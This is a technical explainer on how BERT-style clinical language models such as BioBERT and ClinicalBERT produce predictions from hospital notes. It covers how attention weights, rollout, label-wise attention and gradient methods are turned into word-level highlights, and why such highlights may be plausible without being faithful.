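# Using attention in BioBERT-style clinical language models to find the words behind a prediction

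## How a BioBERT-style model turns a clinical note into a prediction

Hospital staff write much of the medical record as free text, including admission notes, nursing notes, radiology reports and discharge summaries. BioBERT and its relatives are neural networks that take this text as input and return a probability, for example that the patient will be back in hospital within 30 days, or that a certain billing code applies. They belong to the BERT family of language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2018. Clinicians want reasons for a prediction, which a probability alone doesn't provide. Many papers therefore print the note with some of its words highlighted, often those with high attention weight, a quantity the model computes while producing the prediction. A high attention weight doesn't by itself show that a word had much influence on the prediction. To see why, one has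 to know roughly how the model turns a note into a probability.

### From words to tokens

Suppose a note reads "Diabetes and hypertension, on clonidine." (Clonidine is a drug for high blood pressure.) BERT has a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 entries, and the software splits any word missing from it into pieces that are present. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Gu, Tinn and colleagues, 2020) lists how this affects common medical terms. "Diabetes" stays whole, "hypertension" becomes `hyper` and `##tension`, and "clonidine" becomes `cl`, `##oni` and `##dine`. The two hash signs mark a piece that continues a word.

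Each of these units, whole word or piece, is a token. The comma and the full stop are tokens too (punctuation tokens, with no letter or digit in them). The software then adds two special tokens, [CLS] at the front and [SEP] at the end, so that five words have become twelve tokens:

`[CLS] diabetes and hyper ##tension , on cl ##oni ##dine . [SEP]`

The pieces often have no medical meaning on their own. The tokenizer splits "naloxone", the antidote to opioid overdose, into `na`, `##lo`, `##xon` and `##e`, so anyone who wants to highlight the drug has to combine four scores into one.

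Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of 768 numbers. This vector is the sum of one vector for the token itself, one for its position in the text, and one for the segment of the input it belongs to.

### Twelve layers of attention

The standard model, BERT-base, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and 110 million parameters, as Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, describe it. Each layer gives every token a new vector that mixes in information from the other tokens. The mixing follows a formula from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*:

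$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for that token. The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold these vectors, one row per token. The product $QK^{T}$ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The head divides these dot products by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key vector (64 in BERT-base, which divides 768 among 12 heads). Without this division, the dot products could grow so large that the softmax would pass almost no learning signal back.

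The softmax turns each row of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1 by raising $e$ to the power of each entry and dividing each result by the sum of the results in that row. For example, scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Each row of the softmax matrix is one token's attention vector, and each entry in it is an attention weight. For the note above, the attention vector of [CLS] has twelve entries, one for each token including [CLS] itself. This vector is separate from the token's query, key and value vectors. Multiplying the softmax matrix by $V$ gives each token an average of all the value vectors, weighted by its attention vector.

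The twelve heads of a layer do this in parallel, each with its own matrices. The layer joins their outputs, adds the token's old vector, and passes the result through a small feed-forward network that treats each token separately. So a token's new vector depends on much more than its attention weights. A five-word note split into twelve tokens has a 12-by-12 matrix of attention weights in each of the model's 144 heads, or 20,736 weights in total. At BERT's maximum of 512 tokens, there are about 38 million.

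### The classifier

After the last layer a classifier takes the final vector of [CLS] and, in the usual arrangement, ignores the rest. [CLS] stands for no word, so anything its vector contains about the patient has arrived there through attention. Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath (2020), in *ClinicalBERT*, predict readmission within 30 days in this way:

$$P(\text{readmit}=1 \mid h_{\text{[CLS]}})=\sigma(W h_{\text{[CLS]}})$$

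Here $h_{\text{[CLS]}}$ is the final vector and $W$ a set of learned weights. Their product is the logit, the model's raw score, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 about 0.88. (In the experiments a small three-layer network took the place of the single multiplication.)

A model that assigns many codes at once must compute a logit for each code. Many such models replace the [CLS] step with label-wise attention, a final layer that computes a separate attention vector over the text for every code. *Code Like Humans* (2025) describes PLM-ICD, a widely used coding model of this kind, as a BERT encoder that takes the text in chunks of 128 tokens and passes its output to an attention layer that has one learned vector per code.

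Real notes are longer than five words. Feng, Shaib and Rudzicz (2020), in *Explainable Clinical Decision Support from Text*, gathered each patient's notes into one document and found that 2,842 of 5,147 documents exceeded BERT's limit. The readmission model deals with this by cutting a patient's notes into $n$ stretches, predicting from each, and combining the highest probability with the mean:

$$P=\frac{P_{\max}+P_{\text{mean}}\,n/c}{1+n/c}, \qquad c=2$$

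If four stretches have predicted risks with a maximum of 0.8 and a mean of 0.3, the patient's predicted risk is 0.47. Attention weights connect only tokens within the same stretch, so a highlighted passage can explain at most the prediction for its own stretch.

### The hospital data and the usual tasks

Nearly all of this research uses data from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The MIMIC-III database contains de-identified records from its intensive care units, covering 58,976 admissions of 38,597 patients between 2001 and 2012, with about 2.08 million notes. MIMIC-IV is its larger successor.

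The notes are useful for training because they come with outcomes. To predict readmission, Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath removed newborns and patients who died in hospital, which left 2,963 positive and 42,358 negative labels. Death after discharge is rarer still. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) uses 49,832 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, of which about 1,830 belong to patients who died within 30 days. Diagnosis is another common target. Feng and colleagues predict which patients with signs of systemic inflammation will turn out to have sepsis, and delete every sentence containing "sepsis" or "septic" so that the model cannot rely on a stated diagnosis.

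Another task is ICD coding. The International Classification of Diseases gives every diagnosis and procedure a code, and hospitals bill by these codes. The American version, ICD-10-CM, has over 70,000 codes (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*), and a coder has to pick the handful that apply to a discharge summary thousands of tokens long. The task is useful for studying explanations because a coder can usually point to the phrase that justifies a code, which nobody can do in quite the same way for a readmission.

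### What text the models learned from

A BERT model learns in two stages. In pre-training it sees unlabelled text in which the software has picked out 15% of the tokens, mostly replacing them with a mask, and it learns to predict the originals. BERT did this on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *BioBERT*, took the finished BERT and continued its pre-training on biomedical research papers, keeping the old vocabulary so that the two models would stay compatible. ("Immunoglobulin" therefore still falls into seven pieces.)

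Research papers read differently from nursing notes, so two groups soon trained models on hospital notes instead, and both named the result ClinicalBERT. One is the readmission model above. The other comes from Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, and its best-known version, built on BioBERT, is also called BioClinicalBERT. In a paper, "ClinicalBERT" may refer to either. Gu and colleagues trained PubMedBERT from scratch with its own vocabulary, which has "naloxone" as a single token. The newest models in the family build on ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign that accepts much longer input. Lee, Wu and Chiang (2025) adapted it to medicine in *Clinical ModernBERT*, as did Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025) in *BioClinical ModernBERT*.

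| Model | Starting point | Further pre-training text | Longest input |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | BERT | PubMed abstracts (4.5 billion words) and PubMed Central articles (13.5 billion) | 512 tokens |
| ClinicalBERT (readmission model) | BERT | MIMIC-III notes | 512 |
| ClinicalBERT / BioClinicalBERT | BERT or BioBERT | about 2 million MIMIC-III notes | 512 |
| PubMedBERT | none | PubMed text only | 512 |
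| Clinical ModernBERT | ModernBERT | PubMed abstracts, MIMIC-IV notes, medical codes with their descriptions | 8,192 |
| BioClinical ModernBERT | ModernBERT | biomedical papers (50.7 billion tokens) and 20 clinical datasets (2.8 billion) | 8,192 |

The text a model is trained on affects its performance, though sometimes only slightly. On a test of whether one clinical statement follows from another, Alsentzer and colleagues report 77.6% accuracy for BERT, 80.8% for BioBERT and 82.7% for BioBERT with further training on notes. In Feng and colleagues' sepsis and mortality tasks, BioBERT did no better than plain BERT, while BioClinicalBERT beat both. The length of input a model accepts can matter more. When the task is to mark which of 14 conditions a patient's notes describe, Sounack and colleagues measured an F1 score (which balances missed labels against false ones) of 26.6 for BioBERT and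 58.1 for the base version of their own model, and they credit part of the gain to the longer input. MIMIC supplies over 95% of the clinical text in their 20 clinical datasets, so that text is less varied than one might expect from 20 datasets.

In the second stage, fine-tuning, the developer adds the output layer, trains the model on notes with known outcomes, and adjusts all the parameters to make the predictions fit. Devlin and colleagues warn that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful summary of the text before this stage. Fine-tuning usually also changes the matrices that produce queries and keys, so the downloaded BioBERT's attention weights are no guide to those of a readmission model made from it. Some developers leave the pre-trained part frozen. Feng and colleagues, for example, use BERT only to produce token vectors and train new layers on top.

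### Encoders beside large generative models

BERT-style models are encoders, which process a whole text at once, in both directions, and do not generate text. Large generative models can also predict outcomes or list codes when prompted, but they have not made encoders obsolete in clinical prediction, at least in the research literature.

The gap between supervised encoders and prompted generative models is widest in ICD coding. On the full set of MIMIC-III codes, Wang and colleagues measured an F1 score of 59.7 for PLM-ICD and at most 5.7 for the small generative models they prompted. They mainly argue that this comparison is unfair to generative models, which become competitive after training on the task itself. *Is Clinical Text Enough?* (2026) likewise found that supervised encoders were the most effective at predicting deaths among French heart-failure patients, while generative models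 of 4 to 7 billion parameters performed poorly. The paper notes that hospital hardware often can't run larger models.

Other results are mixed. In *Integrating Text and Time-Series into (Large) Language Models to Predict Medical Outcomes* (2025), Llama 3.1 ranked patients better overall, but BioClinicalBERT scored best on the measure that gives more weight to the rare positive cases. Generative models did clearly better on terse ambulance notes in *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction* (2026), where DeepSeek-R1 reached an F1 score of 0.56 against 0.49 for ModernBERT. Most of these comparisons involve open models of modest size, so they are weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems, but they do explain why a hospital with limited hardware might still choose an encoder.

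Encoders are also still used as parts of larger systems. *A multimodal generative model for structured and unstructured electronic health records* uses BioClinicalBERT's [CLS] vector as its summary of the discharge note.

### Plausible highlights and faithful ones

The ClinicalBERT readmission paper is a good example of how attention came to serve as an explanation. Huang and colleagues fed the fine-tuned model one sentence about a man with heart failure and sepsis and plotted the attention weights from one of its 144 heads. In that head, "chronic" and "acute" received high weight from every query token. They interpret a high weight between two tokens to mean that the interaction predicts readmission, and add that "chronic" is intuitively a predictor. In this demonstration, they did not check whether removing the word would change the predicted probability.

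Using attention to explain predictions is common. *From explainable to interpretable deep learning for natural language processing in healthcare* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a scoping review of 42 papers, selected from 4,147 search results from 2018 to 2022. It separates "interpretable" methods, which are part of the model's design, from "explainable" ones, which are applied afterwards. Attention was the most common interpretable method, with 11 of 29 uses, ahead of feature importance with 8. The review also criticizes the field for lacking systematic evaluation. Its classification arguably presumes that attention explains a model's predictions, which does not follow from attention weights being part of the model's design.

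Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what a qualified person finds convincing, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model used. Feng and colleagues are unusually direct about seeking plausibility. They write that attention offers plausible rationales for use in practice, even if it may not completely represent the model's behaviour.

An attention highlight can be plausible to a clinician without being faithful to how the model made its prediction. In an invented example, a model gives a patient a 0.81 probability of dying within 30 days, and the attention display highlights "metastatic lymphoma", which convinces an oncologist. But the note also contains a row of dashes from a template that only the palliative ward uses. Deleting "metastatic lymphoma" lowers the probability only to 0.80, while deleting the dashes lowers it to 0.30. Deletion is an imperfect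 test of faithfulness, but a difference this large is hard to explain away. Although highlighting the dashes would have looked absurd to the oncologist, it would have shown the hospital that the model was using the template to identify the ward.

The dashes are a realistic example, since Mu and Chen list templates, separators and boilerplate among the features that clinical models exploit. Suppressing such features during fine-tuning corrected a false alarm on one real discharge note.

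## Getting one score per word from the attention weights

BERT-base computes 144 matrices of attention weights for every text, but highlighting a note requires one score per word. Reducing the matrices to these scores involves choosing which layer to use, how to combine its heads, which token's attention vector to use, and how to handle special tokens, word pieces and notes longer than 512 tokens. There is no standard method, and different choices can rank different words highest, even with the same weights.

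### Which layer, and whose attention vector

The usual choice is the attention vector of [CLS] in the last layer, because the classifier takes the final [CLS] vector as input. If that is its only input, the other tokens' attention vectors in the last layer can't affect the prediction. In lower layers they can, because information passed from "acute" to "sepsis" in layer 5 may reach [CLS] in layer 9.

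The last layer's attention weights refer to positions more than to words. By that layer, the vector at the position of "sepsis" contains information from all over the text, so a high weight there shows only that [CLS] drew on the mixture. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured this effect in a small transformer, with 6 layers of 8 heads, that they had trained to predict from the beginning of a sentence whether the coming verb would be singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" marker, recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared the resulting ranking of tokens with the ranking by [CLS]'s attention weights.

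Over 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, close to zero in layers 2 to 4, and 0.29 in the last. Above the third layer, the weights were almost uniform. This is a toy task, so the figures won't apply to a clinical model, but they make it doubtful that the last layer is the best to read just because it is nearest to the classifier.

### One head, the mean or the maximum

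The 12 heads of a layer can behave very differently. Putelli, Gerevini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Behaviour of BERT's Attention for the Classification of Medical Reports*, sorted all 144 heads of an Italian BERT that they had fine-tuned on 5,752 chest CT reports. Their tool is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for two identical probability distributions and 1 for two that have nothing in common. For each token $w$ with attention vector $a_w$ they compute

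$$\nu_w=\text{JSD}(a_w\,\|\,s), \qquad \varepsilon_w=\text{JSD}(a_w\,\|\,u)$$

where $s$ puts all the weight on [SEP] and $u$ spreads it evenly over the text. If $\nu_w$ is 0.5 or less for at least half of the tokens, most of the head's attention vectors point to [SEP], and the head counts as Mixed. The average of $\varepsilon_w$ divides up the remaining heads. Below 0.4 the weights are spread widely (a Broadcast head). Above 0.7 they are concentrated, usually on the token just before or after (an Offset head). In between are Local heads, which mostly link tokens within a sentence, and Not Local heads, which link a token to itself, to its other occurrences or to similar words. A third divergence, from a vector with all its weight on the token itself, separates these two groups.

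Most heads in the first two layers were Broadcast, most in the middle layers were Local, and most in the last layers were Mixed. The thresholds for these categories came from looking at heads on the same hospital's reports, and 10 to 15 heads changed category from one report to another, so the boundaries are rough.

This variety makes it harder to get one score per word. A mean over heads includes Broadcast heads, which flatten the scores, and Offset heads, which for [CLS] may favour the first word of the note. A maximum preserves the signal of a specialized head, but a single odd head can also determine the result. Putelli and colleagues consider it much harder to derive a single measure of word importance from BERT than from older networks with one attention mechanism, and they don't propose one.

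The table gives invented attention vectors of [CLS] in three heads, for the text "diabetes on insulin and clonidine".

| Token | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| diabetes | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| on | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| insulin | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| and | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
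| cl | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| ##oni | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| ##dine | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| [SEP] | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Excluding [SEP], the mean across heads ranks "diabetes" first, while the maximum ranks "insulin" first because one of the three heads gave "insulin" a lot of weight.

### Special tokens and word pieces

[SEP] has the highest score in both of the last two columns. This is also common in real models, and a later section explains why. Highlighting a separator wouldn't help a clinician, so it is natural to drop [CLS] and [SEP] and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. In the mean column, the remaining weights add up to 0.64, and dividing by this raises "diabetes" from 0.20 to 0.31. The words keep their order, but the display no longer shows that [SEP] had the largest weight. In a note where the special tokens have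 95% of the weight, rescaling would raise a word's weight from 0.02 to 0.40.

The result also depends on when one rescales. If one drops the special tokens and rescales each head before taking the maximum, "diabetes" scores 0.46 (0.22 divided by 0.48, from head 2) and "insulin" scores 0.42 (0.38 divided by 0.90, from head 3), so "diabetes" ranks above "insulin" under the maximum as well.

The tokenizer has split "clonidine" into three pieces. Its score is 0.08, which puts it third, if we take the average or the largest of the pieces' mean weights, but 0.24, which puts it first, if we add them. Summing is defensible because attention weights are shares of a total, so the sum is the share that went to the whole word. But it favours words that are missing from the vocabulary, and in clinical text many of those are drug names and diagnoses, the words that a clinician expects to see highlighted.

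Some displays show the word pieces without joining them, which can also mislead. Putelli and colleagues point out that `no` in the Italian reports can be a negation or the first piece of "nodulo" (nodule), so a highlight on it could mean either.

### Notes longer than 512 tokens

An average MIMIC-III discharge summary has about 1,500 words or 2,000 tokens, according to *PLM-ICD* (Huang, Tsai and Chen, 2022). The simplest way to fit it within BERT's limit is to cut off the end, but the words removed then have no score, and accuracy falls. When Huang and colleagues shortened the input of an older coding model from 4,000 words to 512, its F1 score fell from 57.5 to 47.3.

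The alternative is to split the note into stretches. Franz, Shrestha and Paudel (2020), in *A Deep Learning Pipeline for Patient Diagnosis Prediction Using Electronic Health Records*, adapted the ClinicalBERT readmission model to predict 281 categories of diagnosis. Their discharge summaries averaged 4.6 stretches, and the notes from a patient's first three days averaged 7.3. Like the readmission model, theirs combines the predictions from the stretches but not the attention weights. Each stretch has its own [CLS] token, whose attention weights sum to 1. Simply rejoining the stretches can therefore give a word in a stretch that barely affected the predicted risk as high a score as a word in the stretch that determined it.

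One could correct for this. With four stretches, the readmission formula equals half the highest prediction plus a sixth of each of the other three. A word in the riskiest stretch should then get three times the score of a word with equal attention in another stretch. Huang and colleagues, who devised the formula, don't give a rule for adjusting the attention weights this way.

PLM-ICD avoids the problem by joining the token vectors from all the stretches before its attention layer, which applies a single softmax over the whole note. Weights from different stretches can therefore be compared directly. An earlier coding model, BERT-XML, applies label-wise attention within each stretch and keeps the highest probability for each code, so its weights are comparable only within a stretch.

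### Attention rollout

Attention rollout tries to deal with the mixing of information across layers by tracing the weights back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema start from the fact that each layer adds a token's old vector to the output of its attention heads. They represent this by averaging the layer's attention matrix $W^{(l)}$ (itself the mean over heads) with the identity matrix $I$, and then multiply the results across all $L$ layers:

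$$A^{(l)}=0.5\,W^{(l)}+0.5\,I, \qquad R=A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}$$

The [CLS] row of $R$ has one score per input token, and the scores still sum to 1. Each token's score is the sum of the strengths of all paths from that token to [CLS], where a path's strength is the product of the weights along it.

Suppose a model has two layers and three tokens, [CLS], "acute" and "sepsis". In layer 1, "acute" gives 0.8 of its attention to "sepsis" and 0.2 to itself, while the other two tokens attend only to themselves. In layer 2, [CLS] gives 0.8 to "acute", 0.2 to itself and nothing to "sepsis", so a display of that layer alone would leave "sepsis" blank. After averaging with the identity matrix, the [CLS] row of layer 2 is (0.6, 0.4, 0) and the "acute" row of layer 1 is (0, 0.6, 0.4). Multiplying the two layers' matrices gives scores of 0.60 for [CLS], 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for "acute" and 0.4 × 0.4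 = 0.16 for "sepsis". "Sepsis" now has a score because [CLS] attends to the position of "acute", which already contains information from "sepsis".

Abnar and Zuidema also propose attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could flow from each token to [CLS]. The amount of computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so the method is impractical for a full 512-token input.

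On the singular-or-plural task, both methods did far better than raw attention. In the last layer, the rank correlation with the effect of blanking out tokens rose from 0.29 to 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But the gain almost vanished on a more realistic model that is also more relevant to BioBERT, a DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) fine-tuned to tell positive from negative film reviews. This test used input gradients for comparison, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each token's vector. On 100 examples, the correlation was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

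Part of the explanation may be that rollout omits the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, and gives the old vector and the attention output equal weight in every layer, whatever their actual sizes. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words like "influence" only for what the rollout calculation encodes, not for the exact changes in the model's vectors.

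Rollout also gives a word the same score for every label. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) makes this point about image models, where the map is the same whichever class has the highest logit. Raw [CLS] attention has the same limitation. In the diagnosis model of Franz and colleagues, all 281 probabilities come from one [CLS] vector per stretch of text, so heart failure and diabetes would have the same highlights.

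### Label-wise attention

Medical coding needs separate highlights for each code, and label-wise attention provides them. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, introduced a coding model of this kind called CAML. It is a convolutional network and predates BERT, but the last step is much the same in later models. Let $h_n$ be the vector at position $n$ of the note and $H$ the matrix of all these vectors. Each label $\ell$ has a learned vector $u_\ell$, and the model computes

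$$\alpha_\ell=\text{softmax}(H^{\top}u_\ell), \qquad v_\ell=\sum_n \alpha_{\ell,n}h_n, \qquad \hat{y}_\ell=\sigma(\beta_\ell^{\top}v_\ell+b_\ell)$$

Here $\alpha_\ell$ is the label's attention vector over the note, $v_\ell$ summarizes the note for that label alone, and the learned weights $\beta_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$ turn the summary into a logit. To explain a code, Mullenbach and colleagues find the position with the largest attention weight and extract four words there, plus five on either side for context. A physician later rated these snippets.

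PLM-ICD puts a BERT-style encoder underneath and one more transformation in between:

$$Z=\tanh(VH), \qquad A=\text{softmax}(WZ), \qquad D=HA^{\top}, \qquad p_i=\sigma(\langle L_i,D_i\rangle)$$

$V$ and $W$ are learned matrices, row $i$ of $A$ is the attention vector of label $i$, $D_i$ is that label's summary of the note, and $L_i$ is a learned vector that turns the summary into a logit. With 8,921 codes and 2,000 tokens, $A$ has nearly 18 million entries, but each code uses only one row. There is no need to choose a layer or combine heads, and there is no [CLS] query whose attention vector has to be picked out.

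This layer is also closer to the output than any of BERT's own heads. In CAML the logit is a sum over positions, apart from the offset:

$$\beta_\ell^{\top}v_\ell=\sum_n \alpha_{\ell,n}\,(\beta_\ell^{\top}h_n)$$

A position's contribution to the logit is its attention weight times a second factor, which can be large, small or negative. Suppose one position has a weight of 0.5 and a second factor of −1, while another has a weight of 0.2 and a second factor of 4. The first lowers the logit by 0.5 and the second raises it by 0.8, but a display of attention weights would highlight the first as the main reason for the code.

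It is also hard to know which words a position stands for. In CAML, each $h_n$ comes from a window of ten words, so we can trace a high weight to a short phrase. In PLM-ICD, $h_n$ has passed through every encoder layer and may contain information from anywhere in its stretch of up to 128 tokens. A later section reports how well PLM-ICD's highlights match the evidence that medical coders mark.

Label-wise attention improves predictions. CAML reached an F1 score of 0.539 on the full set of MIMIC-III codes, compared with 0.419 for a convolutional network that used the same summary for every label. This improvement does not show that the largest attention weights identify the reasons for a particular code.

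There is little evidence for individual displays of this type. In *TransICD*, Biswas, Pham and Zhang (2021) trained a two-layer transformer from scratch with label-wise attention and printed one excerpt twice, once for each of two codes. The words "urinary tract infection" were dark for the urinary tract infection code. For a coronary bypass code, those words were lighter and "coronary artery" stood out. The contrast illustrates well how label-wise attention can highlight different words for different codes, which [CLS] attention can't do, but they checked it only by eye.

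Nguyen and Ji (2021), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models With Label Attention for Biomedical Text Classification*, added label attention to BioBERT, with the query for each label coming from a written description of it. Their example is an abstract about general pathological conditions with "abscess" highlighted. They did not test the highlights quantitatively and refer readers to the CAML study, whose results are for a different network. Their attention layer also has 12 heads, so getting one score per word still requires choosing how to combine them.

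### What published displays have shown

The ClinicalBERT readmission figure, in which "acute" and "chronic" stood out in one head, was an untested illustration. Huang and colleagues describe the one sentence it shows as representative of MIMIC-III notes. They don't say which layer the head belongs to, how they picked it, or what the other 143 heads looked like. They plot the attention vectors of all the tokens, but if the head is in the last layer, only the [CLS] vector could have affected the prediction.

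Franz and colleagues fine-tuned a model to recognize hypertension from discharge summaries. They also plotted a single head, which had a high weight on "failure", and only inspected it. They repeat the claim that a high weight means the interaction between two tokens is predictive of the task. The softmax formula doesn't guarantee this, because a head computes its weights from queries and keys without reference to any label.

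Zhao, Diao and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of different feature extraction methods for applicable automated ICD coding*, came closer to testing such scores. They fine-tuned a small Chinese model, with four layers and four attention heads per layer, on diagnosis summaries from a heart hospital. They scored each character by the largest attention weight it received from any head in the top layer. Whether they took only the top character or up to the top five, 73% to 75% of the selected characters also appeared in the names of the patient's ICD codes.

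That measurement covers a whole test set, but it assesses plausibility. A diagnosis summary consists largely of disease names, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how often randomly chosen characters would match. They also didn't remove the characters to see whether the codes changed. For English text, they show one record with the code for unspecified pain, where the top five words were "durogesic" (a fentanyl patch), "rescue", "pain", "increasing" and "paracetamol".

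In *Comparing Pre-trained and Feature-Based Models for Prediction of Alzheimer's Disease*, Balagopalan, Eyre and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT-base on transcripts of 156 people describing a picture, half of whom had Alzheimer's disease, and visualized the attention weights of [CLS]. Some of the weight went to content words such as "water" and "boy", but some went to "uh" and "um" and to the separators between utterances. They suggest that attention to separators roughly counts the utterances, which is possible, but they didn't test it.

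They compared the two groups on 509 hand-built features and found that people with Alzheimer's mentioned fewer of the things in the picture. This supports the idea that the content words are informative. The differences in pauses and fillers were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so there is no such support for "uh" and "um". But a difference between the groups does not establish what BERT used.

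*Investigation of improving the pre-training and fine-tuning of BERT model* (Su and Vijay-Shanker, 2022) uses research papers instead of clinical notes. Its BioBERT model decides whether a sentence states a relation between two entities, for example that one protein activates another. An added attention layer over the final token vectors excludes [CLS] and [SEP] before computing the weights, so the weights need no rescaling. In three example sentences, the weight fell on "trigger words" such as "activates" and "inhibit". Ordinary BioBERT had got all three sentences wrong and the new model got them right, so they are a poor sample of the new model's usual behaviour.

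Su and Vijay-Shanker's second analysis is more convincing. They averaged each word stem's weights over a whole dataset and listed the top ten stems for each task. Most are trigger words ("interact", "bind", "phosphoryl"), though "human" and "novel" also appear. But they counted only the three words around each entity, where trigger words usually are, so the list can't show high weights elsewhere. Their classifier also receives the [CLS] vector alongside the new layer's output, and removing that vector lowered BioBERT's F1 score on two of the three tasks. The displayed weights therefore cover only one of the two routes by which words affect the prediction. These analyses also relied on inspection and didn't test whether a trigger word changed the output.

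### Choosing a head after looking

With 144 heads to choose from, it is easy to find one that looks sensible. Suppose that attention had nothing to do with the prediction, and that each head had a 5% chance of putting its highest weight on a word that a clinician would find relevant. If the heads were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be $1-0.95^{144}$, or 99.9%. Even at 1% per head, it would be 76%. These figures are only a guide, because real heads are not independent. Choosing the sentence as well makes a striking picture even easier to find. A head that someone picked because it looked right is therefore almost no evidence that the model relies on the highlighted words.

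The remedy is to choose the layer, the head and the way of combining scores before seeing any results, or to choose them on one set of notes and report results on another. Putelli and colleagues did this only in part. They found interesting heads by inspection, guessed what each one did, and then counted how often the guess held. One head in layer 7 linked "Non" and "lesioni" (no lesions) in 86% of more than 800 cases. Another, in layer 9, linked "pulmonary" to "artery" in only 58% of 1,090 cases, a weakness that a single well-chosen sentence would have hidden. However, the cases came from the same collection of reports where they had found the heads, and they measured links between words, not whether a report's classification depended on those links.

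They also tried to repeat an earlier finding that the words with the most attention in a document belong to the vocabulary specific to its subject. The attempt failed on the radiology reports, and they suggest this may be because nearly all the reports share the same vocabulary.

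## Getting one score per word from gradients

A gradient measures how much the model's output would change if the numbers in a word's input vector changed slightly. It accounts for every path through the layers from that vector to the output, whereas attention weights cover only part of the calculation.

### The gradient of one token

Let $f$ be the logit for a label and $x_i$ the input vector of token $i$, with its 768 numbers. The gradient $g_i$ also has 768 numbers:

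$$g_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}, \qquad f(x_i+\delta)\approx f(x_i)+g_i\cdot\delta$$

If one entry of $g_i$ is 0.6, raising the matching entry of $x_i$ by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.006. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all tokens, much like the pass used in training to adjust the parameters.

Each label has its own logit and therefore its own gradients, so heart failure and diabetes can have different highlights even in a model with a single [CLS] vector. Taking the gradient of the readmission model's combined risk also makes words from different stretches of a long note comparable, because the scores then include the weight of each stretch.

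The simplest score for a token is the size of its gradient, usually the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). For example, if the gradient had three entries instead of 768, with $g=(0.6,-0.5,-0.1)$, its L2 norm would be 0.79 and its L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) would be 1.2. The mean would give this token a score of 0 because the positive and negative entries cancel, even though the output is quite sensitive to it.

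A gradient's size is never negative, and Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* that taking absolute values makes it impossible to tell evidence for a prediction from evidence against it.

### Input×Gradient

Input×Gradient keeps the sign by taking the dot product of the gradient with the token's own vector:

$$s_i=g_i\cdot x_i$$

If the token in the example has the vector $(0.5,-1,2)$, its score is $0.3+0.5-0.2=0.6$. In a linear model the coefficient times the value is exactly what a feature contributes to the output, and Input×Gradient carries this idea over to networks. (AttInGrad, a method from research on medical coding, multiplies this score by the attention weight.)

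Multiplying the gradient by the whole vector assumes that the slope at the actual input stays the same all the way down to zero. Often it doesn't, because a network isn't linear.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a small example of how this goes wrong. Take the function

$$f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from then on. One can think of $x$ as the amount of evidence for sepsis in a note. At $x=2$ the output is 1, and without any evidence it would be 0, so the evidence is decisive. But the function is flat at $x=2$. The gradient is 0, and so is Input×Gradient.

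Integrated gradients deals with this by moving from a baseline, here $x=0$, to the actual input and averaging the slopes along the way. The slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output.

For a text, $x$ stands for all the token vectors together and $x'$ for the baseline. A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps:

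$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\cdot\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\;\approx\;(x_i-x'_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f\!\left(x'+\frac{k}{m}(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

In the example with five steps, the slopes at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4 and the score is 0.8. With 25 steps, the score is 0.96.
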